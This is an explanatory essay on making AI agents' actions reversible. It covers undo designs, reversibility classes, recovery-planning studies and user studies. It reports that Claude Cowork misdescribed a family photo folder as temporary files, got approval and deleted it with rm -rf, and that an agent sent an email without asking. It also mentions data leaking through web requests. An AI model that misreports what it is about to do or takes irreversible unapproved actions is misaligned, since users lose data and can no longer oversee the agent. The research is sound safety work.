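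Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building agents around this idea. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than proposed code. Their software runs the agent's action first, then lets the user keep or undo it. When an action can't be undone, the software limits the possible damage, for instance by withholding the login details for any service the request doesn't mention. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of the agent getting into their bank account.

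For databases, GoEx can keep a change provisional until the user commits to it. For online services, it can have the language model write a call that reverses each action, and it records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one failed reversal can do harm if it was meant to retract a confidential message. They describe a design and working software, but did not test whether users notice bad results in time to undo them.

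### What makes an action reversible

In classical AI planning, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter conditions for agents. Something must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They propose five classes, shown here with illustrative examples:

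| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Go ahead |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

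The condition about outsiders rules out undoing a disclosure. Deleting a message removes the text, but its readers still know what it said. An agent can also disclose data while it appears only to be reading, because a request for a web page can carry private text to the site. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded test runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Requiring approval before every change would have paused the agent before 18 of those actions. Requiring it also for web visits made after the agent had read data would have paused it before all 29, and added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs.

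Assigning the classes takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft labels with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible has a similar weakness, because a model made it by looking at single function calls. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where version control is common, so the share could well be higher for an agent that handles someone's email.

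### Drafts, bins and saved copies

Personal computers already offer several ways to preview or undo a change, and each has gaps.

| Means | What it offers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A chance to read a message before it goes out | Anything already sent, and unsaved text if the agent closes the page |
| Dry run | A preview of what a command would change | Anything that changes between the preview and the real run |
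| Recycle bin | The return of files deleted in the usual way | Files deleted with many shell commands |
| Version history | Earlier saved versions of a file | Files outside the tracked folder, and versions nobody saved |
| Snapshot | A file, folder or disk as it was at an earlier time | Good work done since then, and effects elsewhere |

Closing a browser tab can erase an unsaved draft, even if the tab is reopened. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered it from a rich-text editor.

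By default, Claude Code also deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the last one, and it keeps them for only the 100 most recent restore points. Anthropic warns that rewinding usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts, and that it skips files that are links to other locations. Rewinding a session may therefore restore only part of the folder.

Whether an action on an online service can be undone depends on the provider. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services return undo instructions with each call, including any deadline for undoing the action. It predicts that some services would reverse an action without refunding the payment, and that others would offer no undo at all.

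### The same command in different folders

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop. As Landymore reports in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent mistook a folder holding 15 years of family photos for an empty one, and its script deleted the folder with `rm -rf`. The command doesn't ask for confirmation and bypasses the trash, but Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restored the photos.

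According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked Davidov for permission to delete what it called temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. His approval was useless because the description was wrong. Undoing the deletion worked only because of how the computer happened to store its files.

Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf photos` in four different places:

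| Location of the folder | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| iCloud Drive | Good for 30 days, the period given in Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* |
| A Git project that has saved versions of the photos | Good, unless the deleted folder also contains the project's history |
| A local folder with no backup | Poor |
| A shared drive that somebody else runs | Depends on whether they kept a copy |

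*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes deletion from a remote store as irreversible when the agent's software doesn't control that store, since the software can't restore the file by itself. A harness that checks only the command would treat all four cases alike. The harness could instead copy the file first and treat the deletion as restorable only after confirming that the copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi use this rule for changes to private files, and return to the stricter class if the copy fails. More simply, the agent can move files to the trash, where the user can check them later.

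### When people don't want the old state back

Restoring an earlier state can erase good work done since then. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent changed a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

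Restoring the earlier state may also not repair all the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that shares a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel. Deleting the message restores the channel, but someone should also check who can still open the file, tell the people affected, and send the file to the accounting team that was supposed to get it.

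To find out what people value in a repair, Li and colleagues first recruited 20 people with programming skills and showed them descriptions of harm by an agent, each with two recovery plans. Participants chose a plan and explained what they liked and disliked about both. From 40 responses, the researchers derived eight criteria: how comprehensive the plan is, how closely it focuses on the problem, how likely it is to succeed, how fast it is, whether it prevents a recurrence, whether it avoids new harm, how well it informs those affected, and how far it respects the user's choices.

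Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the one they would want from each pair, making 1,130 judgements in total. With the other ratings equal, an extra point for speed or focus on the five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by a little under 30%, while an extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by about 27%. People seemed to prefer a quick, narrow repair, such as stopping a harmful program, to a thorough one, such as reinstalling the whole system.

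The individual figures need some caution, because likelihood of success had almost no effect on people's choices. People surely care whether a repair works, so the criteria probably overlapped in their minds. They also often disagreed with each other. On 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though the length and artificiality of the scenarios may have contributed. In the first study, one person wanted the immediate harm stopped first, while another rejected a plan that only stopped the harm and didn't address the damage already done. An agent that picks a repair without asking could easily pick one its user doesn't want.

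### Ranking the recovery plans

Li and colleagues used these judgements to help an agent choose among repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each problem, and the researchers tried two ways of ranking them. In one, GPT-4.1 compared the plans in pairs using the eight criteria, and the plan with the most wins came first. In the other, a much smaller model that they had trained on the 1,130 human judgements scored each plan. The agent then carried out the top plan and could adapt it along the way.

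The test, BackBench, had 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop, including recovering files, stopping malicious programs and dealing with exposed data. The agent had either 15 or 50 steps. Thirty people watched pairs of videos of the repairs and chose the better one. A statistical model of their choices gave these results:

| Method | Rating above the unaided agent | Estimated chance of being preferred to it |
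|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the eight criteria | 75 points | 61% |
| Model trained on human judgements | 120 points | 67% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and they were clearest in the tasks limited to 15 steps. The evidence that training on human judgements works better than the written criteria is weaker, because the difference was within the margin of error and an AI judge ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

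The unaided agent also had no separate planning stage, so some of the improvement may have come from writing a plan before acting. A comparison with an agent that followed one of its ten plans at random would have shown how much. The ratings also only compare repairs with each other, so they don't show how often the repairs fixed the problem. A method can win two-thirds of its comparisons even if both repairs leave some of the harm in place.

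### What students regretted delegating

Users may object to an action even when it leaves nothing to repair. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that could send email, write files and run commands. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

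| Task | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that users accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had gotten their approval before acting. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this.

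The email also received the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the regret may have been about quality. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others matter more than high stakes, because students were relaxed about the assignment check. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it, so it took no irreversible action. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. Students strongly wanted to approve this kind of email, but the study can't separate the effect of its irreversibility from the effect of a professor reading it.

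People who want a prompt also don't always use it well, as the approvals in Anthropic's trial showed. But an email preview is probably easier to judge than a shell command, because the sender knows the recipient and can read the whole text.

### Whether undo can replace approval

If people approve dangerous commands without noticing, it is often better to drop approval prompts and rely on undo for actions the user can reverse. A saved copy of the photo folder would have protected Davidov better than the prompt he answered.

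However, undo helps only once somebody has noticed the harm, and people often miss errors in finished work. Claude told Davidov what it had done, but if it had reported success, he might not have looked for the photos until the 30 days were over. The experiment by Li and colleagues did not test whether the harm would be noticed, since it gave the agent a description of the harm at the start. A user who relies on undo therefore needs to check the work before the saved copies expire, in a way that would reveal missing files. Comparing the list of files before and after the run would do that better than looking at a neat folder.

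A mistake may be harder to undo once other actions have built on it. Suppose an agent enters a wrong total in a spreadsheet at 10:00 and emails an invoice based on it at 10:20. Correcting the spreadsheet is enough before 10:20, but after that the customer still has the wrong invoice. The prompt asking the user to approve the email should therefore show where the total came from as well as the recipient's address.

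Later changes can even make an undo command reverse the wrong action. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a version of a project in Git, and then a colleague saved a newer one. The command meant to undo the agent's version instead removed the colleague's from the current history and left the agent's in place. Checking for changes before running the command prevented this, but someone then had to undo the agent's version by hand.

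A good undo screen may also reassure people more than it should. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which marks an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and previews what a rollback would restore. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it, while two ordinary agents without a restore function never did. In a separate study, 37 people reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM than with a chat interface, although the researchers kept the outcomes the same in both. More trust could lead users to check less, even though a rollback can fail.

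Some irreversible actions can wait until the user has checked the work behind them. An agent could save the invoice as a draft, finish the spreadsheet and let the user review both together. A wrong total is easy to fix until the user sends the draft. Waiting would delay the invoice, though, and it wouldn't suit a booking that might sell out.
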